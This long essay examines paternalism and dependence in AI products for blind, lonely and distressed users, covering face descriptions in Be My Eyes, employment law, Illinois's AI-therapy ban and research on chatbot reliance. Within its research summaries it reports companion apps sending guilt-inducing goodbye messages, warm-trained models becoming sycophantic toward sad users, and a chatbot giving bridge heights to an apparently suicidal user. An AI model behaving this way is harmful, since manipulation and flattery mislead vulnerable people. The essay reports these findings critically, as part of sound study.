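Adults sometimes want to use a product that may well do them more harm than good. A blind woman who knows that volunteers read medicine labels more accurately than her app may still prefer the app, because she doesn't want a stranger to see what she takes. The best grounds for overruling her are that she misunderstands the risk or that the danger is severe. But some restrictions on dependent users have little to do with protecting them. In 2023, OpenAI limited what an app for blind people could tell them about faces, mostly to protect the people in the photos.

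### Soft and hard paternalism

In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the riders. A law against drunk driving mostly isn't, because it protects everyone else on the road.

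Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference only when a person's choice isn't substantially voluntary, for example because they are misinformed, or temporarily to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits interference with the free and informed choices of a competent adult. John Stuart Mill gave the standard example, a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, only a hard paternalist would keep holding him back.

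Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected the hard kind. Dworkin thought rational people would agree to some hard paternalism as insurance against their own lapses. But he put the burden of proof on the authorities, and wanted them to use any available method that leaves people free, even if it costs more.

Suppose the woman with the two medicine boxes believes that her app looks up each box in a database, when it generates a likely description of the photo. Stopping her to explain this is soft paternalism, while refusing to answer even after she understands is hard paternalism.

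A company could object that it isn't interfering with the user, only declining to offer something. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that refusing to help can be paternalistic too. If a friend asks you to help him put up some shelves, it is paternalistic to refuse because you think he should learn to manage without you, but not because you are tired. Similarly, a company isn't being paternalistic if it leaves out a feature for reading medicine labels because it can't afford to test it. It would be if it had a working feature and switched it off for blind people because it didn't trust them to use it sensibly.

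Users can waive a restriction only if it protects them and nobody else. A user can accept the risk of taking the wrong tablet, but she can't consent on behalf of a stranger in her photo to an AI naming him.

### Protection that shut people out

Disabled people have good reason to distrust restrictions meant for their benefit. Robert Perske, an American chaplain who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about the "dignity of risk" in 1972, after seeing Scandinavian services let such people live and work with fewer precautions than American services did. He argued that there could be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", because ordinary life involves risk and people shielded from all of it lose the chance to learn and to be adults.

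Perske's argument applies to risks that come with doing something worthwhile, such as relying on an imperfect app to live alone. Users gain no dignity from being exposed to errors that the app's developer could easily have prevented.

The United Nations disability convention of 2006 turned much of this thinking into law. Its general principles include the freedom to make one's own choices. Article 12 recognises disabled people's equal legal capacity and requires governments to give them any support they need to exercise it. In 2014, the committee that oversees the convention concluded that decisions about adults should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences, not other people's view of their best interests. The convention binds governments, not app companies, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. Still, it suggests trying to help a person decide before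 deciding for them.

A cautious rule can harm the people it singles out. In 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from early drug trials, even if they used contraception. The advice was mainly meant to protect fetuses, so it wasn't purely paternalistic, but much of the harm fell on women. Researchers use early trials to learn how the body handles different doses, and they were learning this mostly from men. The agency withdrew the advice in 1993. A company that excluded blind people from its product tests would have a similar gap in its knowledge.

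### The missing faces

Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI with blind and low-vision people in March 2023. The app ran on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could take images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the app had nearly 200 testers at first and 16,000 by September, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand who ran an employment agency, was an early tester of the app. In a hotel bathroom, he used it to tell which dispenser held shampoo and which held conditioner. Then the app stopped describing people's faces to him, with a message that they had been obscured for privacy. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reported in July 2023 that Mosen felt he should get the same information as a sighted person.

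The same report gives several reasons for the change. The model could recognise public figures, and OpenAI didn't want to release a facial recognition machine. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, warned that it might also invent a name for someone who was nearly famous. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric data such as faceprints. OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about a person's gender or emotional state. In the system card, OpenAI added that image models had a record of stereotyping and of working less well for some races, and that even a model that was equally accurate for every group could harm some more than others.

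In September 2023, the Be My Eyes app went from blurring faces to rejecting any photo that contained one. David Redmond, writing that month for the Irish charity Vision Ireland, described furious arguments in Facebook groups. Some users had heard descriptions of their children for the first time and could no longer get them. On 18 September, the company sided with the users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It accepted that OpenAI had legitimate privacy concerns, but pointed out that blind people needed descriptions of faces to check their own appearance and enjoy family photos. It wasn't asking for the app to identify anyone.

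Face descriptions returned the next day, shortly after Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy. Joe Lonergan, also writing for Vision Ireland, reported the Be My Eyes founder's explanation that the company had got around the problem by blocking the feature in Illinois. A week after the statement, OpenAI announced that it was designing measures to let Be My Eyes describe people's features without naming them, because of the benefit to blind users. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person.

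This restriction was mostly meant to protect people in the photos and shield OpenAI from lawsuits, rather than to protect the user. The worry about bias was partly for the user's sake, since a blind person may believe a wrong description, but it was also that a description could insult or stereotype the person in the photo.

The restriction went further than those reasons required. When a blind woman takes a photo of herself, the only privacy at stake is her own, and she can agree to give it up. An app can't confirm that the photo is of her without comparing faces, which OpenAI wanted to avoid, but it could have asked her whether it was.

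Redmond compares the dispute to the one over guide dogs in taxis. Society has decided that a blind passenger's right to bring a dog outweighs the driver's objection to having an animal in the car, but it hasn't yet decided whether a blind person's access to information about faces outweighs a stranger's objection to having an AI analyse their face. He took that objection seriously because the app had once told him somebody's name without his asking.

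The comparison works well for descriptions. Every sighted passenger on a bus can see that a stranger has a beard, so he loses little if a blind passenger finds out too. It works less well for names. Sighted passengers can't learn a stranger's name by looking at him, and an app that supplied names could endanger a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband. Blind people have a strong claim to information that sighted people get by looking, but a much weaker one to information that sighted people don't have either.

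### What the app may do now

Be My Eyes tells users on its help page that Be My AI can describe pictures containing faces but can't identify the people in them. On the same page, part of which seems to date from about 2023, the company says the app doesn't describe faces for users in Illinois. It believes its descriptions comply with the state's 2008 biometric privacy law, but is being cautious because lawsuits under that law have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

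That caution may now be excessive. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) reports that a federal appeals court has dismissed a claim against Meta under the Illinois law because the company couldn't use the face scan to identify the man who sued. The ruling fits Be My Eyes' distinction between describing and identifying, although Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

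The company also asks for more consent than it used to. Under Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree that the company and its AI provider may process their faces in ways that would count as biometric scanning in some places. Users who intentionally submit a picture of other people must also guarantee that each of them has agreed. This makes blind users responsible for protecting the privacy of strangers they may be unable to see. A blind man can ask his sister before photographing her, but he can hardly ask everybody at a wedding, and he may not know who is in the frame.

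OpenAI's own usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, ban facial recognition databases made without people's consent and the use of biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. Like the original restriction on faces, these rules mainly protect people other than the user.

Be My Eyes' warnings about medicines, allergens and crossing the street are different because they are for the user's own good, as is its advice never to use the app in place of a white cane or guide dog.

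A warning that leaves the decision to the user is hardly paternalistic. The 2026 terms are stricter, since users must agree not to rely on the app for these purposes. But Be My Eyes then urges anyone who ignores the ban to have a human check the result, so it assumes that people can and will ignore it. The ban may well protect users, but under the same terms they give up all legal claims over harm from a wrong answer, which protects only the company.

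Calling a volunteer isn't always a good substitute for the user either. Mike Buckley, the head of Be My Eyes, told a meeting of blind people about a woman who didn't always want to call because her kitchen might be messy, according to the Braille Monitor (2024). If she feels that way about her kitchen, she may feel it more strongly about her medicine cabinet. (How well warnings and human help work in practice is a separate question.)

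### Microsoft's exception

In June 2022, a year before the dispute over faces, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that claimed to infer emotions, gender and age from faces, or to detect smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. It closed the software to new customers at once and gave existing ones a year to stop using it, but made an exception for blind people.

Microsoft (2022) gave scientific reasons as well as ethical ones. Experts disagree about what emotions are, and a facial expression may mean different things in different countries or situations. The company also worried that customers would use the software to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. According to Fortune, companies had used this kind of technology to monitor job applicants in interviews.

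But Microsoft kept these abilities for "controlled accessibility scenarios" and continued to build them into Seeing AI, its app for blind people. According to ClickYourApp's *Seeing AI* page, the September 2025 version still estimates a person's age, gender and expression. Users can also save photos of friends and coworkers so that the app recognises them later. This lets blind people recognise people they know, much as sighted people do, without the app naming strangers.

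Both Microsoft and OpenAI therefore treated dependence as a reason for more access. The exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. An employer could reject an applicant because software labeled her face angry, while a blind man at a party only wants to know whether his friend is smiling, and he has fewer other ways to find out.

The scientific objection still applies to the exception. If software can't reliably tell from a face whether someone is sad, it can't do so for a blind user, who is also less able to notice the mistake. The case for telling him that a friend has a beard or is wearing glasses is much stronger than the case for telling him that the friend is upset. Microsoft could meet part of the objection by describing facial movements, such as a frown, and letting him interpret them along with the friend's voice.

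Describing the user's own face is a clearer test of paternalism, because nobody else's privacy is involved. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023) suggested using the tool to check one's makeup. Some blind people now ask AI tools how they look. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* quotes the psychologist Helena Lewis-Smith, who is concerned that blind people can compare themselves with other people's photos and with what an AI presents as a perfect version of themselves. They can't check an AI's judgements about their appearance by looking.

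Blind people can dislike what they hear when an app describes their face, but sighted people run a similar risk whenever they look in a mirror or open Instagram, and nobody proposes to take away their mirrors. A company could reasonably make its app describe a face without rating it unless the user asks. Refusing to describe blind people's faces to them would treat them as more fragile than everyone else without any evidence that they are.

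### A rash and a case of asthma

English courts have had to decide whether an employer should dismiss a worker for her own good. Marlene Withers assembled bicycle parts in a factory and had sensitive skin. In April 1956, after about five years of handling grease, she developed dermatitis on both hands. She returned the next month with a clean medical certificate and asked for work. Her employers gave her what they believed was the driest job available for someone with her skills, but the rash came back, and she returned to the same job twice more that year. She later sued, and the trial judge awarded her about £480 because the company had let her keep doing work that carried a small risk.

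The Court of Appeal reversed this in *Withers v Perry Chain Co Ltd* (1961). Lord Justice Sellers thought that making employers turn away willing workers for their own good would restrict individual freedom in a way "foreign to the whole spirit of the common law". Lord Justice Devlin wrote that an employer and employee are not like "a schoolmaster and pupil", and that it was for the employee to weigh a slight risk against "the desirability, or perhaps the necessity, of employment". But he added that an employer who hid the risk might be liable, and that one who knew about a worker's sensitive skin might have to take extra precautions, as Stepney council should have done for its one-eyed mechanic.

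Mr Coxall worked with paint at a Goodyear plant, where the fumes set off asthma, to which he was mildly predisposed. The company's doctor recommended taking him off the job. Coxall knew this but stayed because he needed the income, according to the Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*. In July 2002, the Court of Appeal upheld his award of damages. According to a summary of *Coxall v Goodyear Great Britain Limited*, it was "not for the employee alone to assess the risk", and an employer could have a duty to dismiss someone whose personal sensitivity made an otherwise safe job dangerous. *Can an Employer Be under a Duty to Dismiss an Employee* (2003), a Cambridge Law Journal note, describes this as a duty that could apply even if the worker fully understood the danger and had no other job to go to.

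Both workers needed their wages, so the quality of their alternatives doesn't explain the different results. Lord Justice Simon Brown thought the main consideration was the "actual nature and extent of the known risk". A small chance of a rash is much less serious than worsening asthma. According to the Law Gazette, the deciding factor was that Goodyear's doctor, line manager and health and safety manager all thought Coxall should stop. Nobody at the bicycle factory had reached that conclusion about Withers, whose doctor had declared her fit.

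By analogy, a company may let blind users decide whether to trust its app to read soup tins. But if its own medical advisers and safety staff have all concluded that the app shouldn't read doses of heart drugs, the company can't rely so easily on users' willingness to take the risk. The company would also be taking away less than an employer would. Goodyear would have had to stop paying Coxall unless it could find him other work, whereas an app can decline one kind of question and keep answering the rest.

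The rule could tempt a company not to consult its medical advisers, because their written advice could be used against it in court. The Law Gazette saw a related danger that employers would discuss the options with workers and then leave them with both the decision and the responsibility. Terms of service that make users promise not to rely on an app for medicines seem to shift responsibility to users in much the same way.

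American law gives employers a choice in this situation. Mario Echazabal had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery for more than 20 years when Chevron refused to employ him directly, because its doctors thought the chemicals would further damage his diseased liver. In June 2002, a month before the Coxall ruling, the Supreme Court unanimously held that disability law lets an employer refuse someone a job that would seriously endanger their own health. But the employer must assess the individual rather than rely on assumptions about a disability. Many disability advocates still considered the ruling paternalistic. An AI company usually can't assess each user this way, which is a reason to restrict particular tasks instead of particular people.

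### Consent when the alternative is poor

Devlin referred to the "necessity" of employment, and if Withers had to work or go without money, it seems odd to call her choice free. Similarly, the farmer who can't read and lives an hour from anyone who can may not feel that he has chosen to trust his voice assistant about pesticide.

Consent can be valid even when a person has only one good option. A woman with a burst appendix has no reasonable alternative to surgery, but her consent still counts, and a surgeon who operated without asking would wrong her. Her situation does give the surgeon more power over her, however. If the surgeon demanded her house as payment, we would object to the price but still think the operation was acceptable.

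That distinction helps in judging app terms. A user must accept all of the Be My Eyes terms or use none of its services. She may freely accept the risk of a wrong answer, because it comes with the help she wants. It is more doubtful that she freely agrees never to sue the company, since that term gives her nothing and she couldn't refuse it without losing the volunteers as well as the AI.

Lack of information is often a bigger problem for dependent users than lack of freedom. The blind woman who lives alone in the earlier example gains from her app as long as it is wrong less than 16% of the time. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time and, like the participants in Hong and Kacorri's experiment, she notices half of the errors. She will count mistakes in 10% of answers and reasonably conclude that the app is worth using, when she is losing 2 points per question on average. More experience may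 not correct her estimate, because she will keep missing the same kinds of errors.

Even a careful, competent person who has used an app for a year may not have given informed consent to its risks. This justifies soft paternalism, and the first remedy is to tell her the error rate for photos like hers. If the company has measured that rate and withholds it, it is close to Devlin's employer who hides a danger. If she understands the figure and still wants to use the app for her medicines, only a hard paternalist can object to her doing so.

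Some people would still remove the option because they think poor alternatives pressure people into accepting bad ones. Janet Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues answered a similar argument about selling kidneys in *The Lancet* in 1998. They argued that if the problem is that poverty leaves people with too few choices, taking away the best remaining one makes it worse. Banning the assistant would leave the farmer with a drum he can't read and a two-hour round trip.

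This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the other options stay the same. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1992 that a new option can harm people who would rather not have it, because others can then ask them to justify not using it. A daughter who has always read her father's letters to him might say, "Why don't you use the app?" He can refuse, but he now has to explain why, and he may give in. Withholding the app could then preserve his daughter's reading to him, which he values more.

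Whether it is respectful to remove an option therefore depends partly on what happens to the person's other options. It is usually better to add an option, such as a phone line where callers can have pesticide labels read to them, and see whether people still choose the AI. A lack of money can also narrow people's options. Buckley has warned that poorer users may end up with inferior AI tools, and Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are backing a foundation to keep good tools free.

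### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars companies from offering AI therapy to anyone in the state, including adults who want it. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or decide on treatment by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

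Illinois doesn't allow companies to sell a chatbot as a therapist. In Dworkin's terms, this is "impure" paternalism, because it restricts companies to protect their clients. His example was a ban on making cigarettes. Illinois residents can still legally talk to a general chatbot about personal problems such as a divorce.

The case for the law rests largely on soft paternalism. People looking for therapy are often distressed, sometimes too distressed to compare products. The word "therapist" also implies training and someone to complain to. Illinois already stops unlicensed humans from offering therapy, so it would be strange to let unlicensed software do so. There was also evidence that chatbots could be dangerous. When Moore and colleagues (2025) told several chatbots that a user had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were more than 25 metres high, one replied with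 the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

One argument against withholding a therapy chatbot is that many people can't afford a therapist or must wait months for one. Most people who want therapy are also competent to decide how to get help. And a chatbot designed for therapy may be much better than the ones that gave out the heights of bridges. In a trial that Heinz and colleagues published in March 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half among those who used Therabot, a greater improvement than among those on the waiting list. But researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and the trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist.

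The strongest objection to the Illinois law is that no amount of evidence would let a product like Therabot treat people without a human therapist, even if it outperformed human therapists in ten trials. A release threshold, by contrast, gives a company a standard to meet. The ban would make sense if the state thought therapy must come from a person whatever the results, but it is hard to defend as a way of protecting clients from bad treatment.

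There is little evidence so far about the law's effects. Slingshot AI blocked its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois and complained to users there that the law had shut out apps like its own but not general chatbots. If those users turned to human therapists, the law may have helped them. If they took the same problems to a general chatbot, they may have had fewer safeguards, and if they gave up looking for help, they may be worse off still. A researcher could find out by following people who lost access to Ash and comparing them with users in neighboring Indiana.

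Utah chose a less restrictive approach in 2025, requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limiting what companies may do with users' information and how they advertise to them. This leaves adults free to decide and better informed, though a disclosure may not mean much to someone in a crisis. A state could combine the two approaches by allowing AI therapy only after a successful trial and with trained staff ready to step in, the conditions under which Therabot did well.

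## Dependence that the product creates

A chatbot can partly cause a lonely person's need for it, whereas blind people need help reading labels whether or not anyone sells them an app. If a man spends his evenings talking to a chatbot instead of calling his sister, she may stop calling him. If the provider then withdraws the chatbot, he could have less company than before he tried it.

It is uncertain how often this happens. Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but in trials lasting a few weeks it has mostly made little difference. In one trial from November 2026, people felt slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI. There is little good evidence about older people who live alone, who might gain or lose the most. The harm from withdrawing or changing a product is easier to see, because several companies have already done this to products that people relied on.

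### Dependence found and dependence made

Dependence is "found" if the user would have it anyway and "made" if the product causes it. Many users have some of both. The widower who asks a chatbot about his pills was alone at three in the morning before he had heard of chatbots. But if he then talks to it every evening for a year, stops going to his Thursday card game, and his friends replace him, his best alternative to the chatbot is worse than it was, partly because of the chatbot.

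A lot of the dependence that products create is harmless. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?*, someone who uses GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars without losing any control over their life. Dependence is more serious when people lose something they would miss and can't easily get back, such as a circle of friends.

Dependence also makes it harder to tell whether a product helps. Suppose the widower's loneliness was 6 out of 10 before he had the chatbot, is 7 after a year with it, and would be 9 if the company switched it off tonight. (These numbers are invented.) Someone comparing tonight with and without the chatbot would conclude that it makes him two points less lonely, but it has made him a point lonelier than he was before he had it. The company could therefore harm him by offering the chatbot and again by taking it away.

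Goodin would say that how the widower became lonely makes no difference to what the company owes him. But if history matters, as Kittay argues, he has a stronger claim when the product created his dependence. The company had nothing to do with his wife's death, but it did contribute to the loss of his card game.

A company bears more responsibility for users' dependence if it encouraged that dependence on purpose. De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as ones that made the user feel guilty for leaving. A company that designs its app this way can't treat the time users spend on it as purely their own choice.

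### The lighthouse

American law doesn't generally require people to rescue strangers, but it sometimes holds those who start helping responsible for how they stop. Under section 324 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who takes charge of a helpless person can be liable for bodily harm if they stop helping and leave that person worse off than when they took charge. Under section 323, someone who undertakes a service that others need for their safety can be liable if they perform it carelessly and relying on it causes another person physical harm.

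In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had gone out, damaging its cargo. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working and, if it failed, to notice and either repair it or warn them. The Coast Guard could presumably have closed the lighthouse after giving proper notice.

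These rules would rarely help someone who had lost a chatbot, because they cover physical harm rather than grief. A company also doesn't take charge of a helpless person by selling him a subscription. The rules fit better if an app for blind people stops warning about a hazard without telling its users. But the moral reasoning behind the rules applies more widely. Someone who had no duty to help can acquire one by helping, if people give up other protection as a result.

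### Four weeks with ChatGPT

To find out whether chatbots make people dependent, researchers have to separate the effects of using one from the reasons people start, because lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

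People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, and some may have talked more because they were having a lonely month. This part of the trial is therefore no better than a survey at showing cause and effect.

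The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. With time spent held constant, people who used voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. Because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to one all evening.

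### Relief tonight and friends next year

The best-known evidence for companion chatbots comes from much shorter experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of daily conversations, people also felt less lonely after each one. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

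Longer trials with other comparisons have been less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, so companions are not necessarily addictive for everyone.

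The strongest evidence that AI can displace contact with other people comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They enforced this by blocking more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by about a tenth of a standard deviation) and saw more people in person. The two-week group was still less lonely in a survey that 442 people answered two weeks after the experiment.

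Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, and about 84% used it most often for productivity. But needing help with a spreadsheet is also a reason to talk to a colleague, and some participants said they had asked friends or family questions they would normally have asked AI. The two-week group spent about the same amount of time working as the others.

This doesn't show that an isolated person would be better off without a chatbot. The participants agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they couldn't do without it probably didn't sign up. Participants also needed someone else to ask, whereas the widower at three in the morning would be more likely to go without an answer.

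The only studies over longer periods are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were small. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so some users may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing fewer people.

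Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because some compare the chatbot with a video, where it does well, and others compare it with another student, where it does badly. The length of the study also matters. The widower could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier by the end of the year if the conversations replaced the card game, but an experiment that lasts 15 minutes, or even a week, would record only the relief.

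### Older people living alone

Isolated older people might gain more, because they have less company to lose. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. The agents slightly reduced symptoms of depression. Only three trials, with about 200 people in total, measured loneliness, and their results varied so much that the average was compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. Most of the eight trials tested robots or memory training, so they are weak evidence about modern chatbots.

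In one encouraging trial, Murayama and Takase gave a small talking robot to lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo, and their loneliness fell. But the robot carried conversations with human operators and relatives, so the trial was mostly about contact with people. In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) reanalyzed data from 67 of the participants and found that those who had seen or spoken to others least often improved the most. They warn that this analysis can't show that the robot caused the improvement, because it left out the comparison group of people still waiting for a robot.

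Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) found a similar pattern with AI in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Of these, 168 used AI for companionship. On a three-question scale, users were less lonely than non-users, by 1.6 points among people with few social ties and 0.7 points among people with many. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether using AI reduced loneliness or less lonely people were more likely to use it.

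A small pilot at the University of New South Wales gave a better view of change over time. Reported loneliness among aged-care residents fell by 16% over five weeks with an AI companion, according to UNSW's *Why AI companionship may be part of the future of aged care* (2026). The pilot had no comparison group, so the researchers' attention could explain some of the drop.

*AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, a trial registered by Peking University researchers, has a design better suited to the question. It randomly assigns whole villages to an AI companion or to life as usual, and it was due to end in June 2026. To learn whether the companion leaves people with more or less company, researchers would ideally also count visits and phone calls for at least a year, then see how people cope after giving it back.

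### "Should I shower or eat first?"

Some people already rely on a chatbot for almost everything. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated reliance as moderate if the user had difficulty functioning without AI and severe if the user couldn't function without it. More than one conversation in 10,000 showed severe reliance. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean more than 10,000 such conversations daily. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, were more common, appearing in about one conversation in 300.

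The researchers worked from AI-written summaries and did not read the conversations. In one group of conversations, people consulted the AI before nearly every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. They worried about running out of messages. Some dismissed therapy or family as useless, while others had nobody. In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most people still had some support, so their dependence may be easier to reverse than it looks.

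A single conversation can't show whether the product created a person's dependence or whether it existed before. Someone who asks Claude whether to eat may have been just as unable to decide before, with nobody to ask. The counts also measure conversations rather than people, so someone who starts 20 conversations a day is counted 20 times.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a conflict between what people like now and what is good for them later, though some people may want to defer to the AI. Training a model on these ratings could make people more dependent on it, even if no one at the company intends that.

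### Warm models and sad users

Companies often make chatbots warm because people like them that way. This may make the chatbots less accurate, especially for unhappy users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations with the replies rewritten to sound warmer. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about medicine, general knowledge and conspiracy theories.

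The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. They were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Both tendencies are bad for the widower, who might well write that he has been low since his wife died and that it surely can't be the pills making him dizzy. A company that tested its chatbot only on neutral questions would miss the problem.

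Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth is blamed too much for these declines. They trained three small models on a similar but larger set of conversations, and included versions trained on the unaltered replies. These versions often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones. They suggest that any further training on casual chat can make a model worse at factual questions.

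Ibrahim and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models mostly kept their accuracy. The two teams used different models, amounts of training and comparisons, which may explain the disagreement. The newer study also found a drawback to warmth. When Shi and colleagues trained models on material closer to the tests, all three models did worse on a test of honesty under pressure if they were trained to be warm about everything than if they were trained to match their tone to the task.

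So a company can probably make a chatbot that is both kind and accurate. It could train the chatbot to be gentle about the widower's grief and blunt about his pills, then test it on questions from people who say they are sad.

### When the company takes it away

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

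Users objected to losing GPT-4o for practical as well as emotional reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 27% expressed an attachment to it, and 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Other users had spent months fitting it into their work and complained that losing it without notice had hurt their business. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user compares the old model to a friend and describes crying all morning.

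These people could switch to another chatbot the same day. Switching took the businesses some work but was a real alternative for them. It was less of one for someone who missed a particular model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that much of the reaction may have been grief over losing an attachment rather than a considered judgement that the newer models were worse.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the AI companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app. Users reported that companions they had known for years had become cold, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide helplines. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the January version.

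Second Sight's Argus II retinal implant gave people with a rare eye disease a crude form of vision, using a camera on a pair of glasses and electrodes in the eye. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed it in 2013 under the Humanitarian Device Exemption, an easier route for devices that treat rare conditions. Second Sight later stopped making the implant, and in 2020 it laid off most of its staff. In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris of IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had Second Sight's implants and that some could no longer get repairs.

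People who received Second Sight's eye implants were already blind, but the implants made them dependent on the company, because nobody else could supply parts for a device already in the eye. A failed implant also creates problems the person didn't have before. It can complicate an MRI scan, and removing it requires more surgery. Second Sight's position is therefore close to that of a rescuer who leaves someone worse off, which makes the case for continuing support much stronger than it was for GPT-4o.

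### What continuity could require

A company should at least give notice before withdrawing a product, and the notice period should depend on how long people need to replace it. Two weeks may be enough for someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails. A blind person who has to learn a new app, or find someone to read her post in the meantime, may need months. Companies should also give notice of major changes, since an update can remove what people relied on even if the app is still available.

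Companies could let users export their conversations, settings and anything the chatbot has stored about them in a form that other products can read. This would help the widower avoid explaining his illnesses again. An export wouldn't give a grieving user the same companion, because the personality depends on the model as well as the stored facts. For an implant, the equivalent would be repair manuals, software and spare parts that another company could use.

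A company could run the old and new versions side by side for a transition period, so that people could compare them and go back if the new one failed. It might also maintain the old version for existing users, as Luka did. That costs more, because the company has to keep computers running and faults fixed for a shrinking group. Demanding this forever for every chatbot would be excessive, but it would be reasonable to expect years of support for an eye implant.

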